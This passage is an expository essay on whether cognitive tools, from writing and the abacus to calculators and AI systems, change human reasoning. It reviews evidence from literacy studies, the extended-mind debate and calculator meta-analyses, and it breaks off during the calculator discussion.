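# Do Cognitive Tools Change Human Reasoning? Evidence from Literacy to AI, and Its Bearing on AI-Assisted Thought

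## What it means for a tool to change reasoning

A cognitive tool is an external aid for remembering, calculating or reasoning. Examples include writing, the abacus, the pocket calculator, the search engine and AI systems that draft arguments on request. People get more done with such tools than without them, but researchers disagree about whether using a tool changes how people think, for better or worse, or whether the tool only does part of the thinking for them. Psychologists, education researchers and philosophers have all studied the question, and much of the newest evidence comes from experiments with AI.

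The best-known early statement of the dispute is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth, the inventor of arithmetic and letters, presents writing to King Thamus as a way to make people wiser and improve their memories. Thamus rejects both claims. He says people who learn to write will rely on external marks, stop practising their memory and become forgetful. They will also read many things without being taught, and so will seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant. These are separate objections, because people could misjudge what they know even if their memories stayed sound. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text gets the same words back every time, and that writing is useful only for reminding people of what they already know.

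Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was far more hopeful about tools. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) laid out a research programme for the US Air Force to increase a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems. Engelbart imagined an architect at a screen three feet wide, whose computer works out that one window of a planned house will throw sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person, language, physical artifacts and methods of work, rather than raise anyone's native intelligence. He held that the amplified intelligence belonged to this system. Because training was part of it, a computer's value depended partly on what its user had learned to do.

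Engelbart also had a more ambitious hypothesis, that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads shape their language and thinking. To try this out in reverse, he made a writing tool worse by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, hurried writing had to be larger, and copying a passage twice tired the hand and arm. He reasoned that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records, written fewer long arguments and developed different concepts. That may be right, but the trial showed only how the brick affected handwriting, and Engelbart claimed no more than intuitive support for the rest.

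### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

Thamus worried about what people can do on their own after coming to rely on writing, while Engelbart was mostly interested in what they can do with their equipment. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) introduced the terms that education researchers still use for this distinction. Effects *with* a technology occur while a person works in partnership with it. Effects *of* a technology are changes in the person's own abilities that remain when they work without it.

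Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, illustrated the difference with a metronome. A pianist who plays more rhythmically while the metronome ticks shows an effect *with* the metronome. If months of such practice improve the pianist's general sense of rhythm, that is an effect *of* the metronome. The metronome could help every performance it accompanies without producing any lasting improvement. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the user's "mindful engagement", which would mean that the same device can have different lasting effects on two people who use it differently.

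When the metronome stops, the pianist's sense of rhythm could be in one of four states. It may be steadier than before, or unchanged. It may have weakened because the pianist stopped keeping time unaided. Or, in a beginner who has never played without the metronome, it may never have formed. A weakened skill and an unformed one can produce the same poor test score. An accountant who no longer does long division could score as poorly on it as a child who got a calculator before learning the method, but only the accountant once had the skill.

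The habit that worried Thamus is a case of what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change what a task demands of the mind, so that it takes less mental work. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Much offloading doesn't harm learning, because nobody needed the practice. The worry applies to substitution, where the tool performs a step that the person would otherwise have practised. When the review appeared, Risko said in a press release carried by Technology Networks that little research had yet addressed the long-term consequences of offloading.

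### What a study has to measure

If heavy users of a navigation app have a poor sense of direction, the app may have weakened it, or people who get lost easily may be more likely to install the app. Randomly assigning who gets the tool removes this ambiguity, because the groups then differ at the outset only by chance. Historically, tools were rarely assigned at random. Literacy, for instance, usually arrives together with schooling, which is why psychologists studied the Vai of Liberia, some of whom learned a script without going to school.

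Random assignment is of little use if everyone keeps the tool during the final test, because the result then shows only the tool's effect while people are using it. The study needs a test that all participants take without the tool, after a period in which some of them had it. Several recent trials of AI systems have included such a test. The test also needs to come after a delay, because a test on the same afternoon can pick up fatigue or the awkwardness of losing a familiar aid, and can reward answers that participants will forget within a week. Finally, researchers need a score from before participants had the tool to tell a skill that has weakened from one that never formed.

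Researchers usually report the outcome as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose pupils who practised with a tool average 75 on the unaided test, pupils who practised without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. Then *d* is 5/10, or 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the tool group does better than about 69 per cent of the other group. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five-point difference would give a *d* of 0.25, and the percentage would fall to about 60. A negative *d* would mean that the tool group did worse. Because *d* does not show the conditions of the test, a *d* of 0.5 with the tool in hand and a *d* of 0.5 a month after its removal are quite different findings.

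When getting better at one task also improves performance on another, psychologists call this transfer. Transfer is near when the new task resembles the practised one and far when it does not. The classic experiments appear in Thorndike and Woodworth's *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), published when schools claimed to train general powers of attention and accuracy. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of paper shapes in square centimetres. They then practised on rectangles for a thousand trials or more, checking the true area after every guess, and repeated the original test without checking.

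By the end of practice, the six participants had an average error of about 2.4 square centimetres on the practice rectangles. On test rectangles of the same shape, without the checking, their error fell from 14.0 before practice to 7.2 after it. On triangles, circles and irregular figures of similar size, it fell only from 17.8 to 14.0, and two of the six got worse. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements". Such an element can be a habit of correcting a general bias. Practice had shown one participant that they tended to guess too low, and because correcting for this worked on any shape, their error on the unfamiliar shapes dropped from 28.0 to 5.2.

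Another of their experiments shows why a comparison group matters. Five people practised marking every word containing both *e* and *s* on a page, and took tests with other letters before and after. Eight more people took three of those tests twice with no practice in between. They also became faster, needing 5 to 14 per cent less time on the second attempt, though they overlooked more words. Without this comparison, a reader could have credited the training with gains in speed that came from repeating the test. The samples were tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth called their own experiments rough, so the results only weakly support their sweeping conclusion that the mind is a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations. But the method still applies to tools. If someone becomes quicker at sums by using an abacus, a claim that it improved their reasoning needs a test on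 problems that look nothing like sums.

### How often the tool is there

A tool can raise aided performance and lower unaided performance in the same person. Whether that person is better off depends on how often the tool is available. Let *A* be performance with the tool, *U* performance without it, and *p* the share of occasions on which the tool is at hand. Average performance is then

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*U*.

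A hypothetical person would score 70 if they had never used the tool. After a year of using it, they score 90 with it and 55 without it. If the tool is available on one occasion in five, their average is 62, which is worse than 70. If it is available nine times in ten, their average is 86.5. They break even when *p*, the share of occasions on which the tool is available, is (70 − 55)/(90 − 55), or about 0.43. If their unaided score fell further, to 40, they would need the tool 60 per cent of the time to break even. If their unaided score had stayed at 70, any access to the tool would have been a gain.

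The formula treats all occasions as equally important, but often they are not. A sailor whose satellite receiver fails only in storms has a *p* close to 1 but may still be worse off for having forgotten how to navigate.

Unaided skill also still matters when the tool is always available. Suppose a tool answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, and the user has to decide which answers to accept. A user who knows the subject well enough to catch and correct six of the ten errors finishes with 96. One who corrects a single error finishes with 91, and one who overrules correct answers may finish below 90. All three have the tool for every question, so *p* is 1, but *A* still varies with what the user could have done alone. This matters a good deal for a tool that is often right but sometimes gives wrong answers in a confident tone. It hardly arises with a calculator, which makes almost no errors,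 so the user only has to notice typing mistakes.

### The objection from the extended mind

Some philosophers would say that the unaided test measures the wrong thing. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into gaps. They cite the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits at all. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a brain implant did the same rotation, people would readily count it as part of the player's thinking, and that excluding the button merely because it is outside the skull assumes the point in dispute.

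Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to belief with two characters. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and goes there. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that he also believed it before he looked it up, and that his mind includes the notebook.

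If so, testing a person without the tool would be rather like testing them with part of the brain switched off. The lower score would show only how much the missing part had been contributing. A person who can no longer multiply on paper but always has a calculator would have lost nothing. Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that a real mental ability must be portable, something a person can bring to any situation. They grant that "there is something to this objection", but answer that what counts is reliable access, since brains also fail now and then, in sleep or drunkenness.

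This answer makes the objection depend on four conditions that Clark and Chalmers list. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant, he can easily access its contents, and he automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed the contents at some earlier time, which is why they are in the notebook, although Clark and Chalmers doubt whether this last condition is strictly necessary.

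A guidebook that a tourist opens once does not qualify, but a phone calculator comes close. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers could only ask what would follow if people always carried a calculator. Most people now do, and they have good reason to trust its results. Clark and Chalmers thought that some files on a person's own computer might qualify, but that the Internet would probably fail on several counts unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

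AI systems can meet the condition of availability, but the condition of trust is harder to meet. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) holds that users should not automatically endorse a language model's output, so a person who uses one well is consulting it, and the model is not part of that person's mind. Someone who accepts every answer is closer to Otto's position and runs the same risk. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He walks to the wrong street, and on their account the error is his own false belief.

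In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) still applies the idea to AI and says it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems that draw on non-biological resources. He also calls for what *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as "extended cognitive hygiene," critical practices that keep people from becoming worse thinkers when they delegate thinking. These practices take skill, and users must have some of that skill themselves.

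Philosophers have contested the thesis for decades. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) traces the dispute over the boundary between tool and mind to Adams and Aizawa in 2001 and Rupert in 2009. But who is right matters little for judging dependence on tools. If the calculator is part of the mind, then losing it is worse than the objection suggests, and Clark and Chalmers accept that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Otto keeps his notebook in his own pocket, whereas the user of a commercial AI system has it only as long as the company offers it at a price the user can afford.

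## Reading and writing: lasting changes, and the dispute over abstract thought

If someone took Otto's notebook away, he would still know how to read. Writing depends on marks on a page, but also on a skill that people learn over months or years and keep when the page is gone. Psychologists can therefore study what else learning to read changes by giving readers and non-readers tasks that involve no writing.

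### Hearing single sounds

People who can read an alphabet easily remove the first sound of "cat" to get "at", but adults who never learned to read usually get such problems wrong. In 1979 the psychologist José Morais and colleagues tested 30 illiterate adults in Portugal and 30 others who had learned to read in classes after the age of 15. They asked each person to add a sound such as *p* to an utterance or to remove one, so that "purso" would become "urso", the Portuguese word for a bear. The right answer was sometimes a real word like this one and sometimes nonsense.

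The nonsense answers matter more. *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind* (Huettig and Mishra, 2014) explains that a person can reach a real word by searching memory for something that sounds similar, but has to break the utterance into its sounds to produce the right nonsense. When the correct answer was nonsense, the illiterate adults were right 19 per cent of the time and the late readers 72 per cent. Belgian six-year-olds in their third month of school did slightly better than the illiterate adults.

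People who attend literacy classes may differ in other ways from people who don't, so this comparison isn't conclusive. Two later studies make the case much stronger. Read and colleagues (1986) tested people who could read Chinese characters. Those who knew no alphabet did about as badly as illiterate adults, while those who had also learned one did about as well as late readers. The difference evidently came from learning an alphabet, not from literacy in general. Lukatela and colleagues (1995) tested elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had never gone to school. Some had attended compulsory reading lessons for a month at most during the Second World War. More than 40 years later, only those people did well at picking out single sounds. Some of them may have kept up their reading in between, but this is still a striking effect *of* a tool after very little instruction.

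The change is also narrow. Illiterate adults cope much better with rhymes and whole syllables than with single sounds, and conversation doesn't require isolating a sound such as *p*. But the difference does show up when people repeat unfamiliar words. In a small experiment by Castro-Caldas and colleagues (1998), six illiterate adults repeated 92 per cent of real words correctly, and six literate adults repeated 98 per cent. With invented words, the figures were 33 and 84 per cent.

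### Changes in the brain

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to compare 10 illiterate adults with 22 who had learned to read late and 31 who had learned at school. When readers saw written sentences, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded strongly. The response to written words rose steeply from the illiterate adults to the late readers, then levelled off as reading skill increased. Readers also showed a stronger response to spoken sentences in a region that helps process speech sounds, which fits what Morais and colleagues had found.

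People have been writing for only about 5,500 years, too short a time for evolution to have produced a brain area for reading. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argued in 2007 that reading must take over circuits that serve other purposes. They called the area that reading takes over the visual word form area. Other researchers object to the name because the area also responds to pictures of objects.

The sample also had problems. All ten illiterate participants were Brazilian, while the readers came from Brazil and Portugal. Five of the illiterate participants lived in the countryside and five in cities, their average age was 53, and some had attended literacy classes without much success. Huettig and Mishra therefore ask for replications, ideally with young adults from similar backgrounds.

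Following the same people while they learn avoids some of these problems. For *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017) recruited 51 adults who said they had never been to school, from two villages near Lucknow in northern India. They assigned them alternately to six months of lessons in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or to no lessons. By the end, the trained group knew on average 34 of the 46 basic characters, up from 10, and could read about seven of 86 test words, up from fewer than one. The untrained group made no progress. Scans of people at rest showed that the trained group's visual cortex activity had become more closely coupled with activity in parts of the thalamus and brainstem that help to direct attention and the eyes.

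These figures describe only 30 of the 51 people. Eighteen did not complete the scans, and three moved too much to give usable ones. The trained group shrank by 25 per cent, from 28 to 21, and the untrained group by 61 per cent, from 23 to 9. The people who missed scans were younger than those who stayed and had scored higher on a nonverbal intelligence test. All the investigators knew who had received lessons. As Skeide and colleagues acknowledge, the untrained group had no substitute activity, so six months of studying any intricate symbols might have had the same effect. With nine people left for comparison, the brain result is weak evidence until someone repeats it. The study also has no bearing on reasoning, since the only skills it followed over the six months were recognising letters and reading words.

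### Gains and possible losses

Thamus expected that learning to write would make people forgetful, but Huettig and Mishra found little concrete evidence that illiterate people have better memories in general. When researchers asked people in Liberia to recall folk stories, adults who could read did no better or worse than adults who could not. Oral cultures do produce remarkable feats of memory. Reciters in India have passed on the Vedic chants for as long as 3,000 years, and some of the chants run to tens of thousands of verses. One of the reciters' techniques is to recite each pair of neighbouring words forwards, then backwards, then forwards again.

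People with more education have longer digit spans, meaning they can repeat more digits in order. In one Portuguese study the average was 4.1 for illiterate adults, 5.2 for adults with four years of school and 7.0 for those with nine. Repeating digits is a school-like exercise, so the test may overstate the memory of people who are used to such exercises. These results also don't rule out a narrower version of Thamus's worry, that people remember less of a particular thing once they have written it down.

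Scans by Dehaene and colleagues suggested that written words compete with faces for space in the visual cortex, so another possible drawback of learning to read is poorer face recognition. The behavioural evidence so far suggests the opposite. In one study that Huettig and Mishra cite, illiterate adults made more mistakes with faces than readers did. Learning to tell *b* from *d* also requires people to overcome a natural tendency to treat a shape and its mirror image as the same thing. This is a gain, since readers can tell mirror images apart when illiterate adults often can't.

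Huettig and Hulstijn (2024), in *The Enhanced Literate Mind Hypothesis*, argue that learning to read and then reading a great deal has a broadly positive overall effect, adding to people's knowledge of language and sharpening many linguistic, perceptual and other cognitive skills. The skills they list include predicting the next words in speech, remembering verbal material, recognising objects and faces, finding a target in a crowded display and naming colours quickly. They suggest that these gains come from practice, because reading combines eye movements, attention, memory and the processing of sound and meaning, and frequent readers exercise all of these until they become automatic.

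The items on the list are not equally well supported. Nobody disputes that readers pick up vocabulary and grammatical constructions from books, and the Chinese and Serbo-Croat studies are good evidence that learning an alphabet produces awareness of single sounds. Most of the other items rest on comparisons between people who read well and people who read badly or not at all, and these groups tend to differ in schooling too. In a 2012 experiment on prediction, for instance, Indian participants looked at four objects while listening to a simple sentence that mentioned one of them, such as a door. Good readers began looking at the door well before they heard the word, and poor readers looked at it more than a second later. In a closely related experiment by the same research group, the good readers averaged 15 years of education and the poor readers two. The difference could come from reading,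 from other things people do at school, or from whatever kept the good readers in school for so long.

Familiarity with the test can also affect results. Da Silva and colleagues (2004) asked literate and illiterate adults to name as many animals as they could in a limited time, and the literate group named more. The difference disappeared when they were asked to name food sold in a supermarket. Huettig had made a similar distinction in a review with Mishra ten years before the hypothesis appeared. They judged that learning to read was the more likely cause of improvements in handling speech sounds and scanning a scene, while formal education was the more likely cause of improvements in digit span, syllogisms and reasoning about abstract problems.

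Huettig and Hulstijn think that painting, weaving and cooking may also improve attention, working memory and fine control of the hands, and that reading "is not special" in its potential to enhance the mind. Their hypothesis is therefore much more modest than an older one, that writing made logical thought possible.

### From the alphabet to logic

The older hypothesis began with historians and anthropologists. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) traces it to scholars such as Eric Havelock, who suggested in 1963 that the spread of the alphabet in Greece had changed the basic forms of human memory. In the same year, Jack Goody and Ian Watt argued that it had also laid the foundation for new logical operations. They reasoned that because writing preserves what people said, a reader can lay two texts side by side, notice that they conflict and ask which is right, which is hard to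 do with two speeches heard a year apart. On this view, critical debate and eventually formal logic developed because people could inspect written statements.

The psychologist David Olson applied the idea to individual readers. He argued that literate people come to treat meaning as contained in the text itself. They can see that "John hit Mary" implies "Mary was hit by John", and can draw conclusions from a set of statements without asking whether the statements are true. Olson held that these abilities are the endpoint of mental development in literate cultures and are not universal.

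In Senegal, Patricia Greenfield compared Wolof children who went to school with those who did not. She asked them to group pictures or objects that belonged together, which they could do by colour, shape or function, and to explain their choices. The schoolchildren more often switched principles between trials. They tended to explain themselves in full sentences such as "these are red", where the other children would say "this red", and they could easily say why things were alike. Greenfield took these differences as signs of a general capacity for abstract thought. She attributed it to written language, which has to make sense to a reader who cannot see what the writer is looking at.

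But schoolchildren do much more than learn to read, and Greenfield had no group that could read but had not gone to school. The historical argument does not show that each person needs writing to learn logic. Even if the Greeks needed writing to invent it, forms of argument that once existed only in texts can now pass from teacher to pupil in conversation, as Scribner and Cole point out.

### Luria and the white bears

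The most famous evidence for the strong claim predates it by thirty years. In *The Making of Mind*, the Soviet psychologist Luria describes two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, when the state was collectivising farms and opening schools in villages where most people could not read. He wanted to know whether people's thinking changes when their way of life does. The idea came from his work with Lev Vygotsky, who believed that people first use tools to act on their surroundings and then use signs in the same way to control their own behaviour. Vygotsky and Luria saw a clear example in the knotted ropes that some South American peoples used to help them remember, according to Cole's (1976) *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book about the expeditions.

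The researchers avoided standard tests, which they thought would puzzle people or make them suspicious. They held long conversations in tea houses or around evening campfires, and slipped in problems that resembled local riddles. For example, they said that in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and then asked what colour the bears there were.

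A 37-year-old villager replied that there are different sorts of bears. When he heard the problem again, he said that he had seen a black bear and no others, and that each place has its own animals. The researcher pressed him, and he explained, "We always speak only of what we see". He would trust an old man who had seen a white bear and told people about it, but he had never seen one himself, so he could not say. A young Uzbek then remarked that, going by the researcher's words, the bears must be white. The villager did not change his answer, saying, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!"

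Luria found that illiterate villagers often answered like this, yet he thought they made excellent judgements about matters they knew at first hand and drew conclusions from them quite logically. They had difficulty with premises from outside their own experience, which they distrusted, and they did not take a word like "all" as covering every case. As a result, they treated the problem as a set of separate statements and could not draw a conclusion from them. He concluded that they had not yet acquired the syllogism as a device for reaching conclusions.

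Other scholars have explained the same replies without supposing that the villagers lacked anything. Dolinina (1998), in *Does The Hedgehog Climb Trees?*, reviews several such readings. One, from a 1986 paper by Moore, treats the refusal as an argument: if I could tell, I would have seen; I have not seen; therefore I cannot tell. This has the valid form "if *p*, then *q*; not *q*; therefore not *p*". On this reading, the villager does reason from a general premise, that only a witness can say, but the premise is his own and he won't replace it with the researcher's.

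Another reading is that the syllogism is a genre with rules, like a riddle, and that people learn the rules at school. In one problem from later research, researchers told people that everyone who owns a house pays house tax and that Boima does not pay it, then asked whether Boima owns a house. The expected answer is no. Some people answered that he has a house but no money for the tax. That is the more sensible reply in ordinary life, but a schoolchild knows that the exercise requires an answer based only on the premises.

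Luria's records support both sides. Some villagers who at first refused to say whether cotton grows in cold, damp England eventually answered that "from your words" it could not. They could draw the conclusion but had needed persuading that they should. But refusal doesn't explain the mistakes people made when they only had to repeat a syllogism. One person, given the premises that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal, repeated them as "Do precious metals rust or not? Does gold rust or not?" Someone who merely distrusted the premises should still have been able to repeat them, though someone who didn't recognise the genre might well have garbled them.

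Later work in Liberia, which Huettig and Mishra summarise, also suggests that people without schooling can make the inference. Illiterate adults did badly with the premise that all houses in Liberia are made of iron, because many knew it was false and rejected it. They did much better with the premise that all stones on the moon are blue, about which they had no fixed beliefs. Conflict with prior knowledge doesn't fully explain the response of the Uzbek villager, who knew no more about Novaya Zemlya than the Liberians knew about the moon and refused anyway. But the Liberian results show that adults who can't read will sometimes reason from a premise they can't check.

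Cole, who admired Luria's interviewing, took a similar view. He was inclined to see Luria's "new" modes of thought as ones that people already had and were now applying to an unfamiliar kind of problem. The speed of the change also suggests this. In Luria's related sorting tasks, a year or two of schooling was enough for adults to start grouping objects by category. People can learn the conventions of an exercise in that time, but it would be surprising if they learned to reason abstractly so fast.

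The expeditions could not isolate the effect of literacy. Luria compared five groups that differed in schooling, work and contact with officials as well as in reading. The groups he expected to think in the new way included women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, even though most of these women had almost no training in literacy. Luria himself attributed the new thinking to the whole reorganisation of people's working lives, and above all to formal schooling.

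Luria's results on optical illusions are another reason for caution. According to Huettig and Mishra, he telegraphed Vygotsky that the Uzbeks had no illusions, and his book reported far fewer illusions among illiterate people than among the educated. Yet in a 1934 paper he had written that almost everyone he examined succumbed to them "just as we do". The psychologist Kurt Koffka, who ran those tests, had disagreed with him about what they showed. This makes Luria's summaries less reliable than his transcripts, but it doesn't discredit the syllogism interviews, which he quoted at length.

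### Literacy without school among the Vai

In the 1970s, between 20 and 25 per cent of Vai men in Liberia could use a script that the Vai had invented for their own language about 150 years earlier. They had learned it from one another, outside school. Apart from having this script and being mainly Muslim, the Vai lived much like their neighbours. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports several years of research among them.

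Scribner and Cole first tested the general claim. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks like those Greenfield and Olson based their theories on. People with more years of school did better. People who knew the Vai script but had not gone to school did not differ significantly on any of these measures from people who could not read.

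Next they tested a narrower idea, that writing teaches people to analyse language itself. They asked people to distinguish a name from the thing it names, explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, define words and reason from syllogisms. The script literates did slightly better at a few of these tasks, such as explaining the grammatical mistake. But people's scores on one task were almost unrelated to their scores on another. If learning to write had improved a single underlying ability, people who did well on one task should have tended to do well on the rest.

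After a year of this, Scribner and Cole changed their approach and began by studying what Vai writers did. Literate people sent and received between one and forty letters a month, many of which arrived by taxi. They also kept lists of who had given what at funerals, because the family would have to return the gifts one day. Farmers and craftsmen kept business ledgers in the script, and a few people wrote diaries or family histories. Scribner and Cole identified the skills these activities used and designed tasks that applied them to different material.

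A letter writer can't point at things or see whether the reader has understood. So the researchers taught people a simple board game, in which two players race counters across eight coloured stripes and draw coloured chips to decide their moves. Each person explained the game, without the board or pieces, to someone who did not know it, and also dictated a letter about it to someone far away. In both versions, the men who knew the script gave far more of the necessary information than the men who did not, and nearly all of them began by saying what kind of thing they were describing, for instance a game in which two people race and one wins. Vai letters open the same way, with a sentence telling the recipient what the letter is about.

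Another task was based on a difficulty in reading the Vai script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, although tone changes what words mean. Readers therefore say strings of syllables aloud in different ways, keeping them in mind until they recognise a phrase. Scribner and Cole played people recordings of sentences broken up into either words or syllables, and asked them to repeat each sentence and answer a question about it. Knowing the script was no advantage when the sentences were broken into words, but when they were broken into syllables, advanced readers did better than everyone else, including people who had been reading the script for fewer years.

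Both of these are effects *of* writing, because nobody had a text while they explained the game or listened to the recordings. They are less certain than if they came from a randomised trial, because men who were already good at explaining things may have been keener to learn a script used mainly for letters. The listening result is harder to explain this way, because brighter or more attentive people should have done better with both kinds of sentence, unless the sentences in separate words were too easy to show a difference. In every task, some people who could not read scored as well as those who could.

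Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy is a set of practices, each of which builds the skills it uses. A person who writes letters, for example, gets better at informing someone who is not there. They found that this skill transferred to explaining a game, but that such transfer was limited. They compared their findings with Thorndike and Woodworth's "identical elements" account of transfer, although they complained that nobody had a theory of how to recognise such an element in advance.

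They were also cautious about how much this proved, because Vai writers used their script for only a few purposes and no single person used it for all of them. Where people write for many purposes, they would practise the same skills on many kinds of material, and those skills might come to look like a general ability. Scribner and Cole expected that people who critically analyse texts might well develop the logical habits that Olson described, while people who memorise the same texts probably would not. The Vai results therefore count against the idea that knowing how to read and write is enough to produce abstract reasoning, but they do not show what a lifetime of reading and writing arguments would do.

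### The replies of Goody and Olson

Goody knew the Vai research well, having published on it with Scribner and Cole in 1977. Ten years later he objected that studies of individuals miss the point. Huettig and Mishra summarise his reply as saying that literacy is a historical process whose consequences concern society as a whole.

This defends one half of his original argument but weakens the other. If writing helps people reason by letting them compare and check what others have said, they have that advantage while they have the texts. This effect *with* writing could be enormous even if no reader became more logical without the texts. Tests of Vai adults explaining a board game or sorting objects cannot count against this effect, but they do count against the further idea that each person who learns to read acquires new logical operations.

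Olson replied in 1994 that literacy includes more than basic skills. It also includes the knowledge and skill to use written resources for particular purposes, so simply comparing readers with non-readers can't reveal its full effects. Scribner and Cole had taken a similar position, saying that the effects depend on what people do with texts. Olson's broader definition makes his claim harder to test. If literacy by definition includes skill in reasoning with texts, then a Vai farmer who writes only letters is not fully literate, and his ordinary score on a reasoning task is not evidence against the theory.

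Huettig and Mishra have some sympathy with both men, but they see no good alternative to comparing readers with non-readers. They also doubt that Scribner and Cole had separated literacy from schooling, because teaching any script requires some instruction. The Vai script also leaves so much for the reader to work out that it may resemble the earliest writing systems more than a modern alphabet. A better test would follow adults as they learned a fully explicit script outside school, with one group going on to write letters and another to read and write arguments. Both groups would be given the same reasoning problems before and after.

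## Calculators and the abacus: handing over arithmetic or taking it into the head

A calculator and an abacus can both add 38 and 47. The calculator user presses a few keys and reads the total, while the abacus user carries out each step by moving beads and sees every intermediate result. After enough practice, some people can calculate without the abacus by imagining the beads moving. Imagining a calculator doesn't help with a sum, because the keys and screen don't show how the machine gets its answers.

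David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of cognitive artifact. He calls the abacus complementary, because people who have trained with one are still better at arithmetic when it is gone. The calculator is competitive in his terms, because it replaces a skill and leaves people no better at the task without it, and possibly worse. Researchers have tested both tools in schools, and the calculator has done better than he would predict.

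### What the calculator leaves to the pupil

Suppose 110 pupils are going on a trip in coaches with 48 seats each. A pupil with a calculator has to realise that the question calls for division, and which number to divide by which. The screen then shows 2.2916667. Rounding this to the nearest whole number gives two coaches, which would leave 14 pupils behind, so the pupil has to see that the answer is three. It also helps to have a rough idea of the answer in advance. Because 110 is a little more than twice 50, the result should be a little more than two. Without that estimate, a pupil who types an extra zero and gets 22.9 may order 23 coaches. (Researchers have rigged calculators to give wrong answers to see whether people notice.)

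A pupil using a calculator still chooses the operation, estimates the answer and interprets the result. The calculator could improve these skills by freeing time to practise them. It could also weaken estimation, which depends on knowing number facts such as 2 × 50 = 100 from memory.

### Tests with and without the calculator

In the early 1980s, fewer than one in five American elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons, but researchers had already run dozens of classroom comparisons. Hembree's *Model for meta-analysis of research in education, with a demonstration in mathematics* (1984) combined 79 reports from 1969 to 1982 in a meta-analysis, which converts the results of separate studies to a common scale, usually effect sizes, and averages them. Hembree calculated 529 effects and published the findings with his supervisor, Donald Dessart, in a 1986 journal article.

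In these studies, one group used calculators while another studied the same material without them. In every grade except grade 4, average pupils who had used calculators did better on paper-and-pencil tests of both computation and problem solving. Pupils of high or low ability neither gained nor lost. In grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to damage average pupils' basic skills.

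American schools at the time generally expected children to master all the multiplication tables in grade 4. Calculators may therefore have replaced practice in the year when pupils most needed it, which would be a clear case of substitution. But this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and a bad result in one of several grades can occur by chance. Hembree and Dessart cautiously concluded from the grade 4 result that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times, in all places". Brian Smith combined 24 later studies in 1997 and found no significant effect on achievement in grades 4 to 6.

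Ellington (2000) updated this work in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, which covered 53 studies and 307 effects. Like Hembree, she separated tests that pupils took with calculators from those they took without. The table gives her average effect sizes, which compare pupils who had used calculators in lessons with pupils who had not. An asterisk marks a statistically significant average, one that would be unlikely if calculators made no difference. A dagger marks an average that she could not test because the results behind it varied too much.

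| Skill | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | 0.30* | 0.51* |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | 0.08 | 0.32* (includes some high-ability pupils) |
| Computation, high-ability pupils | −0.31† | included in the row above |
| Understanding of concepts | 0.06 | 0.16* in mixed-ability classes; 0.38* for high-ability pupils |
| Problem solving | 0.12* | 0.20* in grades 6 to 12, excluding low-ability pupils; −0.14 for low-ability pupils |

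In the tests with calculators, only the pupils who had used calculators in lessons could use them, and the others worked on paper. The right-hand column therefore shows effects *with* the tool. The advantage in computation is surprisingly modest for a device that hardly ever makes a mistake. With an effect size of 0.32, the average pupil with a calculator did better than about 63 per cent of those without one. Perhaps the tests contained few sums that pupils could not do on paper.

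With calculators, low-ability pupils did half a standard deviation better at computation but no better at problem solving, where they had to decide which skills a question required. This fits the idea that calculator users must still choose the operation themselves. The contrast is suggestive but uncertain, because the problem-solving figure is an average of eight results that range from −0.96 to 0.73, and Ellington had excluded a ninth, of 1.18, as an outlier.

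The left-hand column is the better test of Krakauer's prediction. If calculators simply replaced a skill, pupils who had used them should have done worse on paper, but most of the figures in that column are zero or slightly positive. The effect of 0.12 on problem solving is small, putting the average pupil in the calculator group ahead of about 55 per cent of the others.

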